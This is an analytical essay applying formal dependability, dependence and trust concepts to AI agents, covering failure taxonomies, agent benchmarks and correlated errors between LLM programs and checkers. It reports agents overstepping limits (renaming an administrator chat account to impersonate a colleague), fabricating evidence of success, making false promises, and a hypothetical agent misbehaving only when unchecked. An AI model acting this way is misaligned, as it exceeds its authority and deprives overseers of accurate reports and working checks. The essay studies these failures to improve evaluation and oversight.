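# Dependability, dependence and trust as formal concepts for judging autonomous systems

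## Where the definitions come from and what they say

Dependability is a concept from computer engineering for systems that people have to rely on, such as cash dispensers, aircraft controls, nuclear plants and radiation therapy machines. It covers several qualities, including reliability, availability and safety, each with its own measures and specialists. Dependence is how far one system would suffer if another went wrong, and trust is dependence that someone has accepted. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing, which is about building computers that keep working when parts break, developed formal definitions of all three terms between 1980 and 2004. The definitions are general enough to cover autonomous systems, such as AI agents and driverless cars, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

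Dependability is hard to define because everything fails sometimes. Jean-Claude Laprie, the French computer scientist who did more than anyone to settle the terms, raised this problem in his lecture slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. He wrote that a system "can, and usually does, fail", and asked whether it is still dependable and when it stops being so. If "dependable" meant "never fails", nothing would qualify, but if it meant "works nearly always", the term would cover a machine whose rare failures kill people.

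In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, decides what the shop owes and sends the money. It handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong. In 1.9% of requests, or 190 a month, the mistake is minor and the customer receives a slightly wrong amount. In the other 0.1%, or 10 a month, the mistake is severe because the agent sends money or personal data to the wrong person. Most people will want to know more before they decide whether this agent is dependable, and the definitions are largely an attempt to specify what else they need to know.

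### From fault to failure

The vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Algirdas Avižienis, Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr. The paper defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, which may be hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other things are the system's environment, and any of them that receives its service is a user. A user therefore need not be a person. The shop's accounting software, which receives a record of every refund, is a user of the agent just as the customer is.

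The function of a system is what it is intended to do, and a functional specification describes that function. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. Correct service implements the function, and a service failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. (The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage, which ends with restoration.)

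Service is correct when it implements the system's function, and the specification is only a description of that function. Suppose the shop's written rule is to refund the list price, but whoever wrote it forgot that some customers had paid less with a discount code. An agent that follows the rule exactly still fails. Avižienis and colleagues class the cause as a specification fault. They concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise this kind only afterwards, from its consequences.

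A fault leads to an error, which can lead to a service failure. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a service failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an error. The error may then spread from one part of the system to another, but the system fails only if the error reaches the service that users receive. In the shop, an out-of-date table of delivery charges is a dormant fault. A request that involves a delivery charge activates it, and the agent now holds a wrong total, which is an error. If a check catches the total before payment, or if the customer withdraws the request, no failure follows. If the payment goes out, the shop has a service failure. The wrong figure then enters the accounting software as an external fault and may cause errors and failures there.

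The words "judged or supposed" in the definition of a fault matter because one can always ask for the cause of a cause, such as why the table was out of date and why nobody noticed. In an earlier version of the taxonomy, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), Avižienis, Laprie and Randell said that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". Where the questioning stops depends on who is asking. A maintenance engineer may be content with the stale table, while a developer will want to examine the process that let it go stale.

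### Two definitions of dependability

The 2004 paper defines dependability twice. The first, which the paper calls the original definition, is the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". The second is the ability to keep service failures from becoming more frequent or more severe than people can accept.

The first definition is deliberately broad, so that it covers reliability, safety and the other attributes. Its key word is "justifiably", because people trust many systems for poor reasons. A shop that has never checked its agent's payments may trust the agent completely, and the agent may even deserve it, but the shop cannot justify that trust. The second definition answers Laprie's question by giving a test for whether a system that does fail is still dependable, based on how often it fails and how severe the failures are.

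Laprie's slides join the two definitions with a "thus", as though service that people can justifiably trust will also be service without too many bad failures. This doesn't quite follow, since a system can do worse than excellent evidence suggested. A system can also stay within every limit while nobody has evidence either way. A sensible judgement of the refund agent needs both definitions, because the first concerns what people are entitled to believe about the agent and the second concerns what it does.

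The second definition is also useful because the first becomes circular when combined with the same paper's definitions of dependence and trust. The paper defines dependence as the extent to which the dependability of one system, B, affects, or would affect, that of another, A. It defines trust as accepted dependence. Dependability is thus defined through trust, trust through dependence, and dependence through dependability. The second definition avoids this circularity because it refers only to failures, how often they happen, how severe they are and what is acceptable.

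By this test, a dependability failure occurs when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The 2001 report calls this a "meta-failure", a failure in the pattern of failures. The refund agent has 200 service failures a month. Whether these amount to a dependability failure depends on the limits set for small errors in the amount and for money sent to a stranger, which need not be the same.

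The 2004 paper first states the test as "more frequent and more severe", but it uses "or" later and in the definition of a dependability failure. The 2001 report also uses "or", which must be the intended reading. With "and", the agent's ten misdirected payments a month could never count against it, however severe, as long as they were rare enough. The 2001 report refers to what is acceptable "to the user(s)" and limits the length of outages, but the 2004 paper omits both phrases. Without "to the user(s)", it is unclear whose acceptance counts, and for a refund agent the shop and its customers may well disagree.

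Avižienis and colleagues list the test among their new contributions as a "quantitative definition", which slightly overstates what it provides. The definition gives the form of a requirement, which states how many failures of what severity are acceptable, for which kinds of fault and in which setting, but it supplies no numbers. They also say in their introduction that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability.

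Under the general concept stand its attributes, the particular qualities that a requirement may name. The 2004 paper gives five, and adds a sixth for security:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. The refund agent is there when a customer writes.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The agent goes on getting refunds right, request after request.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
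- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, for instance to the agent's instructions or its order records.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.
- Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. The agent breaches it whenever it sends one customer's data to another.

Security is then a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with authorisation determining who may do what. Not every system needs every attribute, and some conflict. For example, an agent that stops and waits for a human whenever it is unsure of a customer's identity will leak less data but be less available. The paper also states that a system has these attributes only to a degree, in a probabilistic sense, because no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure.

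### How the wording took shape

Engineers used "reliability" both for a precise statistical measure and, loosely, for the general quality of a machine that people can count on. According to Parhami's *From Defects to Failures* (1988), Laprie proposed in 1982 to end this confusion by using "dependability" for the general quality. Some present-day writers on AI agents still use "reliability" for the general quality.

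Definitions of dependability were older than that. Parhami quotes one from 1960, which defines it as the probability that a system will be able to operate when needed. He objects that this suits only systems that are either fully working or not working at all. The refund agent, for example, can be operating, in the sense of being switched on and answering, when it pays the wrong person. In 1982, Laprie first defined dependability in terms of accomplishing the tasks people expect of a system. Parhami objected to this too, because people who expect too much could blame the system.

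In 1980 the technical committee on fault-tolerant computing of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, and a new working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Seven position papers followed at a conference in 1982. That year W. C. Carter offered a definition that asked for service "such that reliance can justifiably be placed" on it, which introduced the requirement that reliance be justified. Laprie kept the phrase in his synthesis of 1985 but replaced Carter's "trustworthiness and continuity" with "quality", which Parhami thought a step backwards because it was vaguer.

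Parhami defined dependability as justifiable confidence that a system will perform as specified, in a trustworthy and timely manner. This makes dependability the confidence itself, whereas Laprie's line of definitions treats it as an ability of the system that would warrant confidence. Under Parhami's definition, an agent could become more dependable because somebody finished testing it, even if the agent itself had not changed.

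The terms for what goes wrong were also unsettled. In 1982 Avižienis used "failure" for a broken physical part, at the start of the chain, and "crash" for what the user sees at the end. Parhami preferred six terms for six levels, from "defect" in a component to "failure" in the final result. Randell's group in Newcastle preferred to reuse the same few words at every level, so that a component's failure is a fault in the system containing it. The 2004 taxonomy follows this scheme, which suits cases where one company's agent calls another company's software, because nobody has to decide in advance which level is the lowest.

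Laprie's *Dependability* (1992), printed in five languages, consolidated the work and described the aim as "informal but precise definitions". It also brought in security and deliberate attacks, where earlier work had mostly concerned accidents. Work on the 2004 paper began in 1995. The paper added the link from dependability to dependence and trust, and it separated service failures from dependability failures. It also included the test, which three of its four authors had already published in their 2001 report.

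At some point in those years, "trust" replaced "reliance" in the main definition, but the older wording remained in use. IFIP Working Group 10.4, founded in 1980, still defines dependability on its website in terms of the reliance one can justifiably place on a service. Randell (2004), in the May talk *Facing Up to Faults*, presented the reliance wording as the "standard" definition. Randell also offered a simpler version, in which a system is dependable if its failures are "judged sufficiently rare or insignificant". This version requires someone to judge the failures, and Randell allowed that the judge might be another system.

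### The standards bodies' definition

Engineers outside computer science often learn a different definition. For contrast, the 2004 paper quotes a standard that defines dependability as a collective term for "availability performance and its influencing factors", namely reliability, maintainability and maintenance support. Avižienis and colleagues trace this definition to the international telephone organisation CCITT, at a time when availability was the telephone companies' main concern. Laprie's slides give the fixed telephone network's availability as 99.999% or better, which allows about five minutes of outage a year.

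The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard vocabulary, now defines dependability in its online dictionary, Electropedia, as the "ability to perform as and when required". The entry it replaced in June 2024, Electropedia's *dependability* (2015), had the same definition, but its notes still described dependability as a collective term for the "time-related quality characteristics" of an item. A note in the current entry reserves the word "dependable" for items that people have "justified confidence" in, both to work as they want and to meet the expectations that stakeholders have agreed. This is close to the computer scientists' first definition, and even closer to Parhami's. The wording seems stable for now, because dependability was not among the terms up for amendment when the IEC's terminology group met in November 2025. IEC TC 56 (2025) lists those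 terms, which include risk, maintenance and life cycle.

A difference remains. The current notes still list reliability, maintainability, supportability and the resulting availability as the core attributes, and include safety and security only "in some cases". IEC TC 56, the responsible committee, states in *How is Dependability related to performance?* that safety is usually outside the scope of dependability, although the two overlap a good deal.

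This matters more for the refund agent than it would for a telephone exchange. The agent might answer at any hour, recover from every crash within seconds and take updates easily, and so score very well on availability and maintainability, while sending ten payments or disclosures a month to the wrong people. A reliability figure would include those ten cases, but a plain count gives each the same weight as a refund that is a few pence short. The IEC's phrase "as required" can exclude such errors, but only if whoever writes the requirements specifies this. The 2004 definition covers severity whether or not the requirements mention it.

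## What counts as a service failure in an autonomous system

Applying the test for dependability means counting service failures, which requires being able to recognise them. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways service can fail. The system may violate its functional specification, as when the hypothetical refund agent ignores the shop's written rule and pays a customer twice. Or the specification may describe the system's function badly, as the rule that overlooked discount codes did, which results in a specification failure.

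### Why specifications fall short

Specification failures occur in all software, but there are good reasons to expect them to make up most failures of autonomous systems, because people give agents requests in ordinary language that leave a lot out. Cliff Jones and Randell discuss this problem in the opening chapter of *Structure for Dependability* (2006), edited by Besnard, Gacek and Jones. They write that one can ask a joiner to build a bookcase on a particular wall without documenting the details, because there are fairly few ways to interpret "bookcase", but that there are a great many ways to interpret "airline reservation system", so a customer who orders one without a specification will probably not get what they wanted. AI agents often receive requests as brief as the one for the bookcase, for work as open-ended as the reservation system. A customer who writes "please sort out my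 order" might want a refund, a replacement or just a delivery date, and the shop may have no rule for choosing.

Training can make gaps in a specification harder to find. A programmer who has to write code for an unusual case will often notice that the specification doesn't cover it. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour case by case. They train the model on examples and add instructions in prose, and it responds to every request, including those that neither the training nor the instructions anticipated. A gap can therefore stay hidden until someone objects to the result.

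Studies of failed runs have not yet confirmed this expectation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attributed only four of 95 failed AI agent runs to a defective brief. However, nearly all of those agents were working on benchmark questions, which are designed to have definite answers, so the study was very unlikely to find many defective briefs.

Benchmarks also have specification faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and found that a few task definitions left out a legitimate way to help the customer. In some of these tasks, one scoring rule accepted the omitted approach and another penalised it.

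### Who judges that a failure has occurred

If the specification may itself be wrong, something else has to settle whether the service failed. In the 2004 talk, Randell proposed that a system fails when another system judges that it has failed, or could in principle have judged so. Randell (2008), in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, called this "Systems Come in Threes": the system, its environment and a "judgemental system". The judge might be a circuit that detects failures, a person with a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry that meets long afterwards. Randell relied on a judge because listing all the possible failures of a complex system beforehand is usually impractical. In a later message, which Morgan (2020) quotes in *Program Specification*, Randell added that the environment is sometimes also the judge. For example, a customer who receives a refund and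 decides that it is too small is both environment and judge.

The judge can be wrong too, and judges can disagree. Jones and Randell compare this to the British courts, where a higher court can overturn a lower one. Where there is no higher judge, the parties have to agree, accept arbitration, leave the dispute unresolved or resort to force.

The refund agent's count of 200 failures a month therefore depends on who is judging. A shop that counts only complaints will miss most overpayments, since few customers complain about receiving too much, but an auditor who compares payments with orders will find them.

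The words "could in principle" make failure less a matter of opinion. A payment to a stranger is a failure even if nobody ever looks at it, because a judge who knew the facts would call it one. The words don't help when two well-informed judges disagree about what the agent is for. More evidence won't settle that dispute, so the shop and its customers would have to agree on the agent's function.

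An AI agent's judge is often another language model. Cao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 read the full record of each run and list what the agent had done wrong. People then checked 150 randomly chosen findings and confirmed 134 (89%). These checks mainly cover errors that GPT-5 reported, so they measure how often it raised false alarms but not how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, and it performed best. The result may be fair, but a different judge would have made it more convincing.

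A judge also needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, gave a language model the opening steps of coding agents' runs and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. Given only the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs. Given the core requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. The gain was largest for runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, where the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. Each step of such a run can look competent, so the failure shows only when the run is compared with the requirement.

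### How service fails

The same number of failures can do more or less harm, depending on what users receive when the service goes wrong. In a partial failure, some functions fail and others continue, as when the refund agent can answer questions but cannot send money. In a halting failure, all activity stops as far as users can tell. A silent failure is a halting failure in which users receive nothing at all. In an erratic failure, service continues but both its content and its timing are wrong, as when the agent sends a customer contradictory messages at random hours. The agent's 200 monthly failures are content failures, in which a payment or message goes out on time but with the wrong amount or to the wrong person.

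Recent writers on AI agents use "silent failure" differently, to mean a problem that nobody notices. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that tried to move into a folder of code at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the problem until step 23. In the 2004 vocabulary, the wrong folder was a latent error, meaning one that is present but undetected. A failure is unsignalled when incorrect service reaches users without a warning.

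Unsignalled failures can be worse than silence, because a customer who reads that a refund is on its way will wait, while one who hears nothing will eventually write again. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action once the customer had confirmed it, and then did not carry it out.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that it fails only in ways that people can cope with. A system is fail-halt, or fail-stop, if to an acceptable extent it fails only by halting. It is fail-safe if to an acceptable extent its failures are all minor. A fail-halt system is fail-safe only where stopping does little harm. Customers can wait if the refund agent stops, but a driverless car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The refund agent is not fail-safe as it stands unless the shop can accept ten severe failures a month.

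The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied were far from fail-halt. Once a failed run passed the point after which the researchers saw no recovery, the agent stopped promptly in only 18% of cases. In 26% of failed runs, it reported success and fabricated evidence for it. A report of success therefore needs an independent check of the result before anyone acts on it.

The software around a model, called the harness, can make a failure worse. It gives the model its context, runs its tools and tracks its progress. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, and found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The system should have halted with an error message, but instead it had an unsignalled content failure. In 21 of the 25 runs, people who had previously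 labelled the agent responsible had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed. They were looking for the fault among the agents, but the user receives the service of the whole system, including the harness.

### Completing a task, complying with policy and stopping safely

Wang and colleagues describe a task by a specification *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is the outcome that the final state must satisfy, and *I* is a set of invariants, or conditions that must not be broken along the way. *A* is the set of actions that the agent has authority to take, and *B* is its budget of resources. A run passes through states *x*₀ to *x*_T by actions *a*₀ to *a*_{T−1}, with an observation after each action. This allows three different kinds of good result:

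- Task completion requires only that *G*(*x*_T) holds, so that the final state is the desired one.
- Policy-compliant completion requires in addition that every action *a*_t belongs to *A* and that each invariant in *I* holds wherever it applies.
- Safe termination allows the agent to stop short of the outcome, if it declines the task or passes it to a person in a way that the specification permits.

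For the refund agent, *G* might be that the customer has received the amount owed. *I* might require that nobody else sees the customer's data, and *A* might include looking up that customer's order and paying the original card. If the agent opens other customers' orders to work out the right amount, it completes the task but does not comply with policy. If it cannot confirm who the customer is and passes the request to staff, it terminates safely.

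The scheme has gaps. The budget *B* appears in none of the three definitions, so an agent could finish far over budget and still count as compliant. Safe termination should presumably also require that the agent kept to *A* and *I* until it stopped, since otherwise it could leak a customer's data, call for help and count as having terminated safely. Wang and colleagues also define a failure more narrowly than the 2004 definition does, as a violation of the service specification. Under this definition, the overlooked discount codes would not produce a failure.

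The main example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which introduced the simulated company, describes what seems to be the same incident, but in its version the agent renames another user.

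The agent neither completed the task nor terminated safely. It also acted outside *A*, which, as Wang and colleagues read it, did not include changes to the user directory. The chat software permitted the change, so the limit came from the intended scope of the task, not from the agent's access rights. The run would not have been policy-compliant even if the colleague had replied and the server had started.

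How often agents complete tasks improperly depends heavily on what the judge counts as improper. Cao and colleagues rejected between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, depending on the model and the setting. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 95–99% of successful runs on a later version of the airline tasks broke no rule. The two studies used different models and different criteria. The second study checked the agents' actions against encoded rules, and in these tasks a forbidden change to the database often makes the run fail anyway. Cao and colleagues also counted false statements to customers, which leave the database correct. On another benchmark, where agents can more easily complete a task while breaking a rule, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs.

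A system that complies with its prohibitions can still fail to deliver its service, since an agent that does nothing will break few rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model that most often respected the prohibitions did so on 95.2% of the relevant tasks but ranked 14th overall.

### Where failures began in 95 runs

Wang and colleagues took their failed runs from two public collections, mostly from one in which teams of agents answer research questions. An instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record, which covered where the earliest fault behind the failure entered, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it. The team completed 96 records and set aside one run because its final answer was correct, which left 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems.

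Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and usually took most of the run to show. In 42% of runs the original fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in another 26% an agent had made something up. In 68 runs (72%), evidence against the error existed before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent responsible for verifying results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

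These findings depend on a language model's reading, and the researchers had no second set of human annotations to compare it with. They did compare its results with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The model's results were within one step of the human labels in 59% of those runs, though the two did not mark quite the same thing. Hindsight may also inflate the 72% figure, since revealing evidence is easier to spot when the reader already knows the run failed. Hardly any of these agents could change anything outside their test environment, so the sample has no cases with lasting effects like the renamed account.

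The study looked only at runs that had failed, so it cannot provide a failure rate or show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed. Zhao and colleagues' work helps with the second question because they examined 610 successful coding runs as well as 1,184 failed ones. Two people checked the labels on every failure. Signs of error appeared in 74% of successes and 72% of failures. Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. This difference is partly to be expected, since an agent can hardly recover from an error it ignores. Still, it suggests that these agents failed more often because they didn't respond to evidence of error than because they lacked it. Both studies used runs from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the percentages may be out of date.

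### Misconduct by the system itself

Some of this behaviour looks more like misconduct than malfunction, and it is not obvious where it fits among the causes of failure. Avižienis and colleagues divide human-made faults by the objectives of the people involved. Malicious faults come from people who mean to do harm, such as a developer who plants a Trojan horse. Non-malicious faults come from unintended mistakes or from deliberate but bad decisions. Their list of possible intruders includes malicious software, but they class the faults it introduces as human-made. They have no class for a system that works against its users on its own initiative. The closest they come is in their introduction, where they expect some surprises from "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

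Misconduct can still fit their scheme if we trace it to the system's training. The fault is then a non-malicious one that the developers introduced, for example by rewarding the wrong thing. It lies dormant until some situation activates it. The agent's plan is then the error, and a service failure follows if the plan affects the service. This account is practical because it directs attention to people who can repair the fault, without requiring anyone to decide whether a language model has motives.

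The renamed account fits even better into another class described by Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate and non-malicious faults. Human operators cause these faults when they depart from procedure on purpose, either to get past an unforeseen situation or because they do not realise what damage may follow. An agent that cannot find a colleague and renames an account to get round the problem is doing much the same.

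Fabricated success is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of cases began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable, so most were responses to the failure rather than its cause. The timing does not show whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a taxonomy and set of tests for misconduct by AI agents, places the motive in the system itself. It adapts the fraud triangle, a model of human financial crime in which people commit fraud only when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can rationalise the act. For agents, the three conditions become perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. The adapted model is useful for designing tests because testers can vary the threats and opportunities without settling whether the agent has motives in the human sense. It is less convincing as a general account of causes, since the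 agent that renamed an account had an obvious opportunity through its administrator's rights but was under no obvious threat.

A shop could also draw the system boundary so that its refund agent is a separate system with access to the accounts. The agent would then be in the position of the "corrupt insiders" whom Avižienis and colleagues list among possible intruders, and the shop could apply to the agent the controls it already has against dishonest staff.

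Misconduct such as paying the wrong person is a service failure whether or not it is deliberate. But intent affects how well people can estimate the number of failures. If the refund agent misdirects ten payments or messages a month at random, a shop that checks a random tenth of its cases will find about one a month. If the agent misdirected them only when it had signs that nobody would check, the shop might find none, however long it kept checking.

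## How far one system's failures become another's

When the hypothetical refund agent calculates the wrong refund, the agent has failed, but the shop fails only if no person or check catches the mistake before the money is sent. The harm from the agent's 200 failures a month therefore depends on how many become failures of the shop.

Avižienis and colleagues treat system A's dependence on system B as a matter of degree. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B would make A fail, to complete independence, where B cannot make A fail. They contrast this with an older relation called "depends upon", which either holds or doesn't. Component *a* depends upon component *b* if *a* can deliver correct service only when *b* does. Engineers can use the older relation to list the parts that have to work, but not to distinguish a shop that catches half of its agent's mistakes from one that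 catches nearly all of them.

### A simple measure

Avižienis and colleagues say that dependence can take values on a measurable scale, but they don't supply the scale. A simple one follows from two probabilities. Suppose that A calls on B once for each task, and that B fails with probability *f*. Let *c* be the share of those failures that A tolerates, which means that A still delivers correct service. For B to make A fail, B has to fail, which has probability *f*, and A has to be unable to tolerate the failure, which has probability 1 − *c* once B has failed. The probability that B causes A to fail on a given task is the product:

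*f*(1 − *c*)

Here *c* is what engineers call coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism works, given that the error or fault it is meant for has occurred. The factor 1 − *c* measures A's dependence on B, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for total dependence. The other factor, *f*, describes only B. Keeping the two separate fits the definition of dependence as the extent to which B's dependability *would* affect A's. A shop that sends every payment its agent orders is totally dependent on the agent, even in a month when the agent makes no mistakes.

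The more often a task needs B, the more likely B is to spoil it. If A calls on B *n* times and the failures are independent, B spoils the task with probability 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. For example, if *f* is 2% and A tolerates no failures (*c* = 0), B spoils 18% of tasks that need ten calls.

Now suppose the shop adds a checker that examines each refund before payment, and staff correct every mistake it catches. If the checker catches 90% of the agent's errors, the error rate customers see falls from 2% to 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%. But the checker may share some of the agent's weaknesses. If it therefore misses half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, its coverage is only 45%, and 2% × 0.55 = 1.1% of refunds still go out wrong.

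| Arrangement (invented figures) | Coverage | Errors reaching customers | Number a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | 2% | 200 |
| Independent checker | 90% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Checker blind to half of the errors | 45% | 1.1% | 110 |
| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 49.5% | 1.01% | 101 |

The last row assumes that the two checkers' misses are independent for errors outside their shared blind spot. Even so, adding the second checker removes only nine more errors a month, because 100 of the 110 that the first checker leaves are in that blind spot. Making the first checker catch every error it can detect would remove only ten more.

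A single coverage figure also doesn't show which errors get through. If the blind spot covers small and severe errors alike, five or six of the ten severe errors reach customers each month. But if the severe errors happen when two customers have the same name, and the checker confuses the two customers just as the agent does, all ten get through, although the overall rate is still 1.1%. To notice the difference, the shop would need a separate coverage figure for severe errors.

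### Why independently written programs fail together

The blind checker is an example of common-mode failure, in which several components fail in the same way, usually from a shared cause. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which have a common cause and generally produce similar errors. Similar errors are more dangerous because comparing components cannot reveal an error they share.

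Engineers studied this problem closely in N-version programming, where several teams each write a version of the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. Three versions that each fail on 1% of inputs would then produce a failed majority on only about 0.03% of inputs.

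*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program took radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. Every version succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as independence would predict.

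Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed it, and stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They had also drawn a moderate conclusion originally, that engineers should use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors when calculating its reliability.

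The students didn't need to copy from one another to make the same mistakes, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument formally in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. One version then fails with average probability E[θ], but two versions fail on the same input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

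The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, even if the teams work separately. Suppose all of the refund agent's errors come from the hardest 10% of requests, where it fails 20% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 2%. If a second agent were built separately but had the same difficulties, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4% of requests, ten times the 0.04% expected under independence.

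### Shared errors among language models

Language models make it easy to produce several versions of a program or to have one model check another. They also share much of their training material, which is a reason to expect common-mode failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

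Much of the overlap in failures came from one geometric mistake. Some launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in all three programming languages.

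Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across every possible group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Much of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting that program. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot remove an error that most of its programs make.

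*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. It compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of that possible improvement, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Using different models helped, whereas asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows, where checking against a second program would be most valuable.

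Models also tend to give the same wrong answer, so one model may miss another's errors when checking its work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Some agreement above a third is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

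Kim and colleagues also showed that such a model, when used as a judge, overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. This happens because it marks as correct any wrong answer that it would have given too.

The evidence doesn't clearly show whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict the finding about accurate models, but the two studies used different measures. One measured how often two programs failed the same tests, after allowing for how many tests each failed, and the other measured how often two wrong answers matched. Newer models have since overtaken most of those in both studies, so a developer choosing a checker today would need to measure the overlap again.

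A formula helps with that choice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

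The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The result cannot exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. If one model errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, they err together on 0.5% when their errors are independent, and on up to 5% when they are not.

The same mathematics applies to any two kinds of error, including those of the refund agent and its checker. Suppose the agent errs on 2% of requests and the checker misjudges 10%. If the correlation ρ is zero, both err on 0.2% of requests, as with the independent checker. If ρ is about 0.21, both err on 1.1%, as with the half-blind checker. At 0.43, the checker misses every error the agent makes. A correlation that sounds weak can therefore remove most of a checker's value, because the agent's errors are rare.

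Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different model family than the agent's helps less than expected. They used simple classifiers to extract verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on each model's own error rate, and a checker that differs more from the agent may also be worse at checking. Adding more checkers also helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much independent information as two.

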